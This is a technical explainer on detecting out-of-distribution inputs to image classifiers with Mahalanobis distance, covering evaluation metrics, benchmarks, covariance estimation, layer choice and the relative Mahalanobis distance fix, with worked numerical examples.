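# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in feature space: Mahalanobis and prototype methods and their weaknesses

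## What a feature-distance detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can only output "cat" or "dog", so it will give one of those labels to a picture of an airplane, perhaps with high confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example to show that the airplane may happen to share whatever visual cues separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

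A detector adds a second output, a score for how unfamiliar the input is. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input, which can mean handing it to a person, moving to a safe state or declining to answer. Distance-based detectors compute this score by measuring how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training data.

### Feature vectors and softmax confidence

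A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a given layer produces for an image is a feature vector. Detectors usually take this vector from the layer just before the class scores, where it may have about a thousand entries. Researchers call the trained network that produces these vectors the backbone. The final layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. People usually call the largest of these numbers the network's confidence.

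Softmax confidences must add up to one across the known classes, so they only compare those classes with each other. Suppose a cat-dog-horse classifier produces logits of 10, 6 and 5 for one image and 5, 1 and 0 for another. The evidence for every class is weaker in the second image, but the confidence in "cat" is 0.976 for both because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

A classifier can be highly confident on inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and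 vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong.

Hein and his co-authors also proved that this overconfidence can result from the structure of ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks consist of units that pass positive values on and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. The gap between the top logit and the others then grows with the factor, and the confidence approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in that region, which is a very mild condition. The theorem doesn't directly cover real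 images, because their pixel values have fixed limits. But the researchers also scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the legal range. The confidence still exceeded 95% for 99.9% of these noise images.

Confidence can still rank inputs fairly well even when it is a poor estimate of probability. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, another CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which is far too high, but a random CIFAR-10 image got a higher confidence than a random scene about 95% of the time.

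For that reason, distance-based detectors are usually compared with two scores that need only the logits. Maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the confidence itself, and low values mark an input as suspect. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit, and high values mark an input as suspect. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels out. For example, the two cat images above have energies of about −10.02 and −5.02. In a real pair from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

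### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers use, makes this precise by requiring the ID distribution to have almost no probability wherever the OOD distribution has a significant share of its own. A car is OOD for an animal classifier in this sense.

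Distributions can differ through semantic shift, where new classes appear, like the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier, or through covariate shift, where the known classes appear in changed conditions and their labels stay valid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Most benchmarks test only for semantic shift, and Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the right answer is still "dog". A detector that rejects the photograph is therefore scored as wrong, even if blurry photographs come from a different distribution. In practice, whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether the classifier can still recognise the dog.

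OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, as new breeds do for a dog-breed classifier. A harder case, from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), is whether a northern elephant seal belongs to the class "sea lion". It doesn't, and one difference is that sea lions have external ears. Far-OOD inputs hardly resemble the training data at all, like house numbers for an animal classifier. There is no agreed line between the two. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near-OOD sets differed from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also had an obviously different style.

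### Distance in units of spread

Some detectors require changing how the network is trained, for example by adding a term to the training objective or training on OOD examples. Post-hoc detectors compute a score from the outputs or features of an already trained network, without changing it. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that practitioners mostly choose post-hoc detectors because the best backbones were pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few people can repeat that pretraining with a modified training method.

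The best-known post-hoc distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean after rescaling each direction by the spread of the data along it. For a feature vector z, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (the table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), the squared distance is

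D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the features don't vary together, the formula reduces to the squared difference from the mean in each feature, divided by that feature's variance and summed over all features.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1.5 against 3) but much more unusual by this measure, because it is three standard deviations from the mean on its feature, while the first point is only one and a half. If the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 32% of points lie beyond a squared distance of 2.25 and only about 1% beyond 9. When features are correlated, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the same correction along tilted axes.

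The detector computes the mean of each class in a classifier's feature space and scores an input by its distance to the closest mean. This distance might catch unfamiliar inputs that confidence misses. Suppose a feature vector lies in the "dog" direction but far beyond any real dog. Moving the vector further outward raises the dog logit and therefore the confidence, but it also increases the distance to the dog mean, which the detector treats as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images from other classes as the OOD set. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups better than ordinary distance or maximum softmax probability.

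A feature-distance detector is an indirect test of whether an input comes from another distribution. Li and colleagues object that asking whether the input's features are far from those of the training data is a different question, and can have a different answer.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A small example with made-up scores shows how researchers grade a detector. Suppose 20 ID images have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD images have squared distances of 9.5, 18.5, 24, 30 and 41.

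Using the detector requires choosing a threshold. Published tests conventionally set it to accept 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples. Here that means accepting 19 of the 20 ID images, so the threshold is a distance of 19. Two of the five OOD images, at distances of 9.5 and 18.5, fall below it, so the detector accepts them. The share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at this setting is called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is 40% here, and lower is better.

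AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. The example has 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, which make 100 pairs. The OOD image at 9.5 scores higher than 9 of the ID images, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

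AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If two ordinary photographs came out oddly and the two largest ID scores were 35 and 36 instead of 19 and 20, AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.83. FPR95 would double to 80%, because the threshold would have to rise to 35 to keep 95% of the ID images, and four of the five OOD images score below that. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, replacing maximum softmax probability with energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

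The word "positive" in FPR95 means ID, which can confuse readers who think of the detector as an alarm for OOD inputs. A true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. Some papers, such as the medical imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), call OOD the positive class but still compute FPR95 in the usual way. Others reverse the measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that studies which fix the detection rate for OOD inputs at 95% report the share of ID inputs rejected at that point. In the original example, this would mean catching all five OOD images but rejecting 11 of the 20 ID images, so the result would be 55% instead of 40%. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

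Other papers report the complement of FPR95, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. This is the share of OOD inputs caught, so higher is better, and the example scores 60%. In Lee and colleagues' headline result, with CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, this rate rises from 45.6% with ODIN, an earlier method based on softmax outputs, to 90.9% with their method. The equivalent FPR95 falls from 54.4% to 9.1%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports this true negative rate under another name, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, with OOD as the positive class.

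### The test sets that recur

A benchmark consists of one ID dataset and several OOD datasets that, at least in principle, share no classes with it. The most common benchmarks are based on CIFAR or ImageNet. The CIFAR benchmarks use small images and need little compute. The ImageNet benchmarks use ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
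|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes | ID; each also serves as near-OOD for the other |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD for CIFAR |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| SVHN | House numbers | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| Places365 | Scenes | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
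| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that people checked by hand | Far-OOD for ImageNet |

The table uses the roles that Zhang and colleagues assign. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD pair because both come from the same larger collection of images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image in it, after finding that several older test sets contained many pictures of ImageNet objects. They also suggest computing FPR95 for each of NINCO's 64 classes and averaging the results, as *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024)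 does. Some recent work also uses ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, meant for testing semantic shift alone.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets for ImageNet into "near" and "far" by how much difficulty detectors had with them, because with 1,000 varied classes they found it hard to say which images were semantically close. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were sorted. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far ones. For CIFAR, they sorted the datasets by content, so the near sets aren't guaranteed to be harder. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the same score does slightly worse on the far sets (77.8%) than on the near ones (80.3%), though the digits and textures in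 the far sets look much less like the training photographs than the near-OOD images do.

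## Fitting one Gaussian per class and computing the score

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed needs a trained classifier and its labelled training images. It models the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have different centres but the same size, shape and orientation. Fitting them takes one pass through the training data.

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector z. Convolutional networks produce a whole grid of values for each feature, so average each grid down to one number.
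2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class. Compute one covariance matrix Σ from the remainders of all classes together. This is the tied covariance.
4. Invert Σ.
5. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: s(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A high value of s marks the input as unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues negate s to get a confidence score, but the inputs keep the same order from most to least familiar.

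Subtracting the class means makes Σ measure only the spread within classes. Suppose two equally large classes have means of 0 and 6 on some feature, and each has a variance of 4. Without the subtraction, the variance would be 13 because it would include the gap between the classes. An input at −6 would then have a squared distance of 36/13, or about 2.8, from the nearer mean. With the within-class variance, the squared distance is 36/4 = 9, which puts the input three standard deviations from that mean.

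A detector can also do the inversion just once. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance after a whitening transform, which rotates and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. The detector can whiten the class means in advance, whiten each new vector as it arrives, and compare them by ordinary distance.

The same fit gives a second classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. Lee and colleagues used it to add new classes without retraining the network. For each new class, they computed the mean and updated Σ to a weighted average of the old matrix and the new class's covariance. They tested this by training a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the others one at a time. The area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones was 40.0% for Mahalanobis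 distance, 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained as the classes arrived.

### Why Gaussian classes give a softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model with a textbook result about classifiers. Suppose the features of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, and the class makes up a share π_c of the data. Its density at z is a constant times exp(−½D_c²(z)), where D_c² is the squared distance to its mean. The constant is the same for every class because they all share Σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of class c, meaning its probability once z is known, is proportional to π_c exp(−½D_c²(z)). Multiplying out the squared distance gives

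−½D_c²(z) = −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z doesn't depend on the class. It multiplies the value for every class by the same factor, and the factor cancels when we divide by the sum over classes. What remains is

P(c | z) ∝ exp(w_cᵀz + b_c), with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

When the Gaussians share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities are a softmax over weighted sums of the features plus a constant, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. The term quadratic in the features is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

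If two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the features are uncorrelated within each class with variances 4 and 0.25, the formulas give the class at (0, 0) a logit of 0 everywhere. The class at (6, 0) gets a logit of 1.5 times the first feature, minus 4.5. At the point (−4, 2) that is −10.5, so the posterior for the class at (0, 0) is 1/(1 + e^−10.5), or about 0.99997. But the squared distance to that class's mean is 16/4 + 4/0.25 = 20, and the squared distance to the other mean is 41. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of points have a squared distance below 5.99. Only about 1 in 22,000 lies beyond 20, so the classifier is almost certain about an input that hardly ever occurs in either class.

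The second feature doesn't affect the posterior here because the two means have the same value for it. At (−4, 0) the posterior is again 0.99997, but the squared distance is only 4, which is quite ordinary.

So Gaussian classes with a tied covariance imply a softmax posterior, but a softmax posterior doesn't imply Gaussian classes. Suppose all the feature vectors lie on a ring, and each is labeled at random using the probabilities that some softmax layer assigns at that point. The layer then gives the correct class probabilities everywhere on the ring, yet no class is Gaussian. A detector needs an estimate of how much data there is at each point, and the softmax posterior doesn't provide one because it only describes how the data there is divided among the classes.

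Lee and colleagues only wrote that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they showed that the nearest-mean classifier was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so the means and the tied covariance describe the boundaries between classes well. But accuracy depends only on which distance is smallest, and the term that cancels from the softmax also cancels from that comparison. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how the features behave far from every class. A conference reviewer of their paper complained that it didn't analyze whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable, and expected the assumption to fail except very deep in the network. Müller and Hein later found that features often don't satisfy it well even there. The distance can still rank inputs usefully when the assumption fails, but a textbook cut-off like 5.99 no longer accepts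 95% of ID inputs.

### Tied or separate covariances

A separate covariance matrix for each class would be hard to estimate, although it would seem more faithful to the data. With d features, each matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 524,800 for 1,024 features, and all of them would have to be estimated from that class's images alone. ImageNet-1K has only about 1,200 training images per class.

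The problem is worse on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, while the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features in its last hidden layer. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors can show variation in at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 13 directions, so the matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. The tied covariance avoids this by pooling all 50,000 images.

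Pooling has a price when the classes differ in spread. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 on some feature, an equally large class has a variance of 9, and the tied estimate is 5. An input 3 units from the mean of the compact class is three standard deviations out and should have a squared distance of 9, but it gets 1.8. An input 6 units from the mean of the wide class is only two standard deviations out and should get 4, but it gets 7.2. The detector is too lenient around compact classes and too strict around wide ones. The reviewer who doubted the Gaussian assumption also asked why the covariance should be the same for every class, and the convenience of estimation is probably the best answer. (The softmax derivation needs it too, since zᵀΣ⁻¹z only cancels if Σ is the same for all classes.)

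The case for pooling is stronger when some classes are rare. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, studied training sets in which a few classes have most of the images. They attribute part of Mahalanobis distance's failure on these sets to estimating the covariances of rare classes from too little data, and their detector uses a pooled covariance.

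### Shrinkage when samples are few

Even pooling the classes may not provide enough samples to estimate the covariance well. According to *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), the estimate is reliable only when the samples far outnumber the features. It becomes unstable as the number of samples approaches the number of features, and it has no inverse once the features outnumber the samples.

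Errors in the smallest variances distort the distance most, because the distance divides by them. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (2019) shows that modest errors in small variances become immense after inversion with the pseudo-inverse, a common substitute when the covariance matrix has no inverse. Suppose a direction has a true variance of 0.25, but a small sample gives an estimate of 0.01. An ordinary input that lies 0.5 from the mean in that direction should add 1 to the squared distance, but it adds 25 instead.

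Shrinkage reduces such errors by mixing the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − γ)Σ + γ v I,

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance over all features, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the example has one other direction, with a variance of 4, so that v is about 2. With γ = 0.1 the small variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.21, and the ordinary input adds 1.2 instead of 25. The large variance barely moves, from 4 to 3.8. But if the small variance really had been 0.01, the same input would have been five standard deviations out, and shrinkage would have hidden it.

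The choice of γ therefore matters. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for γ that minimises the expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true covariance. It uses only the training features, so γ doesn't have to be tuned on OOD examples. However, a γ chosen to estimate the covariance accurately may not be the best one for detection.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) covers an extreme case of scarce data in text classification, where the detector should recognise requests that an assistant wasn't built to handle. With five training examples per class, detection was poor when the covariance was estimated from only 60 data points. The paper attributes this partly to the matrix having no inverse and considers shrinkage, including the Ledoit–Wolf formula, as a correction.

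*ReMaD* drops the low-variance directions from the inverse covariance matrix, on the grounds that they mostly hold noise that the distance would magnify. The resulting detector can't detect anything unusual in those directions.

Lee and colleagues claimed that their detector works well with small training sets. They trained ResNets on between 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Mahalanobis distance kept a high AUROC at every size, while the softmax scores did not. But even the smallest set had about ten times as many images as there were features, so the test didn't include sets small enough for a tied covariance to fail. Another reviewer thought the comparison was unfair to the softmax scores, because they depend on a classifier that gets worse with less data.

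### Input perturbation and layer weighting

Two additions account for much of the performance that Lee and colleagues reported. Input perturbation changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean and computes the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the image, which tells it for each pixel whether a higher value would increase or decrease the distance. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that brings the image closer to the class:

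x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D²(x)).

The score of the altered image replaces the original score. Lee and colleagues didn't really explain why this helps. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) point to the empirical finding that the distance usually changes faster for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. If the step lowers a typical ID distance from 10 to 4 and a typical OOD distance from 15 to 13, the gap grows from 5 to 9. The step requires running the network a second time and computing the gradient for every input.

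With layer weighting, the detector fits class means and a tied covariance at the end of each block of layers, computes a score M_ℓ there, and sums the scores with weights α_ℓ. Lee and colleagues set the weights by training a logistic regression classifier to tell ID from OOD examples by their layer scores. A layer whose score doesn't help should get a weight near zero.

They measured the effect of each addition on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD set. The results are from 2018 and use an easy far-OOD pair, so they are now useful mainly for showing which additions produced the gains.

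| Score | OOD inputs caught when 95% of ID inputs pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| with input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| with layer weighting | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance detected far more house numbers than softmax confidence did, but far fewer than ODIN, which also perturbs the input. With either addition alone, Mahalanobis distance detected more than ODIN.

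Both additions have settings, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images from the same pair of datasets they tested on. So the detector that caught 96.42% of the house numbers had been tuned with 1,000 images of house numbers. The reviewer who had questioned the Gaussian assumption objected that knowing what the OOD set looks like makes this an ordinary two-class classification problem.

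Lee and colleagues also tuned a version without real OOD images, using adversarial examples instead. These are training-type images with small changes computed to fool the classifier. (They also claimed that the method can detect such images.) On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, according to their poster. ODIN caught 86.6% when tuned on real OOD images and 40.3% when tuned on adversarial examples. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the method's share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The headline result on photographs of scenes fell from 90.9% to 56.6%.

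The loss was smaller on a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, where the share of house numbers caught with CIFAR-10 as the ID set fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%. Mahalanobis distance tuned on adversarial examples beat ODIN tuned on real OOD images in 15 of the 18 combinations of network, ID set and OOD set. The three exceptions all had house numbers as the OOD set. I think this was fair support for the method in 2018, but the size of the gain clearly depended on what data the researchers used to tune it.

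*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the layer weighting because tuning it requires OOD data, and cites earlier reports that such tuning biases a detector towards the OOD set it was tuned on.

### Which layer to use

Without OOD examples, someone has to choose which layer to measure. The last hidden layer is the usual choice, but there is no strong reason to expect it to work best. Training pushes it towards whatever separates the known classes, while earlier layers keep more detail about edges, textures and other simple patterns. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 network often gave a better AUROC than the final features, for instance on scenes and on Tiny ImageNet.

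Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet18 to tell two conditions apart in chest X-rays. They made OOD images by pasting a grey square or a white ring onto held-out scans, and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. The squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, and the last hidden layer did poorly. The rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Weighting the layers to suit one shape made the other harder to detect.

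They then tested real differences between scans, after labelling half of the frontal X-rays in a large public collection by hand. They trained one network to recognise fluid around the lungs on scans without medical devices, and used scans with pacemakers as the OOD set. They trained another for the same task on men's scans only, with women's scans as the OOD set. The diagnosis remains valid in both cases, so these are covariate shifts. The table gives AUROC in percent for two types of network.

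| Network and OOD scans | Softmax confidence | Last hidden layer | Sum of all layers | Sum without last hidden layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pacemakers | 58.4 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| ResNet18, women | 57.0 | 55.6 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| VGG16, pacemakers | 58.3 | 55.8 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| VGG16, women | 56.6 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

At the last hidden layer, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance and slightly worse than softmax confidence. Leaving that layer out of an equally weighted sum over layers improved every result. The figures for the best single layer are an upper bound, because finding that layer required the OOD test scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted a separate covariance to each class, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Lee and colleagues'.

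They propose running several detectors at different depths and rejecting an input if any of them flags it. They split the network into four parts and, within each part, standardised the layer scores using the training data and added them up. With thresholds chosen for pacemakers and women's scans together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD inputs handled correctly) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. Those thresholds again came from the OOD tasks themselves. False alarms also add up. If each of four detectors rejects 5% of ID inputs, together they can reject up to 20%.

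Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger found the same dependence in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) when they tuned Lee-style layer weights on different OOD sets. Shallow layers got most of the weight for one medical dataset, intermediate layers for another, and deep layers for ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that the contribution of intermediate layers may depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate.

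### Combining layers before fitting

Recent methods try to avoid the choice by combining the layers before fitting the Gaussians. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for pretrained transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It calculates an importance weight for each layer, blends the layers' feature vectors using those weights, and computes Mahalanobis distance in the blended space. The method works on a pretrained network without further training. When ID training data are available, the network can also be fine-tuned by adjusting only a small share of its parameters, which Wei and colleagues found to balance classification accuracy and OOD detection well. They report better detection than earlier methods in both settings, on balanced datasets and on datasets with many rare classes.

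*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) instead describes X-Mahalanobis as a weighted sum of separate layer scores. How the layers are combined can greatly change the score. Suppose one feature from an early layer and one from a late layer each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together in ID data. For some input, the early feature is 1.5 and the late one is −1.5. Adding their separate squared distances gives 4.5, which is unremarkable. Blending the features with equal weights gives 0, which is the mean. A joint Gaussian over both features gives a squared distance of 45, because it accounts for the correlation that makes such opposite values very unlikely.

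Hossain and colleagues therefore join the vectors of several layers end to end and fit one tied covariance to the result. Joining all 12 layers of a common transformer with 768 features each would give 9,216 features and a covariance with over 42 million free entries. Because of this size, they keep only the last hidden layer and a few others, and they apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. They pick the other layers by how sharply the spread of the features narrows from one layer to the next. Krumpl and colleagues also join layers, but they keep the main directions of variation and separately score what lies outside them.

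Both methods take their statistics from ID data alone. Krumpl and colleagues report that their method, using one configuration throughout, had the best average AUROC among the detectors they compared on natural, medical and industrial images. They concede that tuning weights on OOD examples can help when those examples resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use.

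## Correcting for variation shared by all inputs

Even with a well-estimated covariance, Mahalanobis distance often misses near-OOD inputs. Splitting the distance into one term per direction shows why.

The covariance matrix Σ of d features has d eigenvectors, v₁ to v_d. These are perpendicular directions along which the features vary independently of each other, at least if they are Gaussian. Each has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which is the variance along that direction. If lᵢ = vᵢᵀ(z − μ) is the distance from the class mean along direction i, then

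D²(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + ... + l_d²/λ_d.

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the mean along one direction. For ID inputs, every term averages 1, regardless of how much of the variance lies along that direction or whether the direction helps tell classes apart.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and the classes are Gaussian. Each term then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared distance of an ID input from its class mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. Suppose also that the inputs of a new class are centered on a point five standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction, and are ordinary in the other 999. The term for the unusual direction averages 26, so the total averages 1,025.

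That rise of 25 is small compared with the ordinary variation of 45. The gap between a random OOD score and a random ID score has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 64, so the OOD score is higher only about 65% of the time, which means the AUROC is 0.65. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 86% of OOD inputs. Using the unusual direction alone would give an AUROC above 0.999. The other 999 terms add the same amount to both groups on average, but their random variation obscures the difference in the one term that separates the groups. With 10 features instead of 1,000, the AUROC would be about 0.99.

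Real networks show a similar pattern. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured each term for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the terms were clearly larger on average for the OOD images. In the remaining directions, the terms looked alike for both groups but made up much of the total.

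### Subtracting a background distance

Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, the background, to all the training vectors without regard to class. It has mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) to class k is the squared distance to that class minus the squared distance D₀² to the background:

RMD_k(z) = D_k²(z) − D₀²(z).

The detector uses the smallest value over the classes as its OOD score. Since D₀² is the same for every class, the nearest class doesn't change. The method has no settings to tune and needs no OOD examples.

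RMD is a likelihood ratio in disguise. The log density of the Gaussian for class k is −½D_k²(z) − ½ log|Σ| − (d/2) log 2π, where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The background has the same formula with D₀² and Σ₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

log p_k(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMD_k(z) + ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ|).

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so it can't affect the ranking. A high RMD means that even the closest class fits the input poorly compared with the background.

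To see what the subtraction does in each direction, suppose Σ and Σ₀ have the same eigenvectors. Let a be the input's coordinate along one of them, m_k the coordinate of the class mean, m₀ that of the overall mean, and λ and λ₀ the within-class and background variances. That direction contributes

(a − m_k)²/λ − (a − m₀)²/λ₀.

The background variance λ₀ equals λ plus the variance of the class means along that direction. If all classes have the same mean along it, then m_k = m₀ and λ₀ = λ, so the direction contributes zero for every input.

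In the example, suppose the classes share their means in the 999 uninformative directions. In the remaining direction, two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and the OOD inputs lie around 8. The background then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. For ID inputs, the RMD averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. For OOD inputs, the class term averages 26 and the background term averages (64 + 1)/10 = 6.5, so the RMD averages 19.5. Subtracting the background term reduces the gap between the OOD and ID averages from 25 to 19.5, but it also reduces the standard deviation for ID inputs from 45 to 1.4. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.65 to about 0.999.

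The cancellation is only approximate when the means and covariances are estimated. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes that differed in only one of 1,024 dimensions, and placed the OOD inputs eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.13%, about the value calculated above for a shift of that size. RMD separated the OOD inputs from the in-distribution inputs perfectly.

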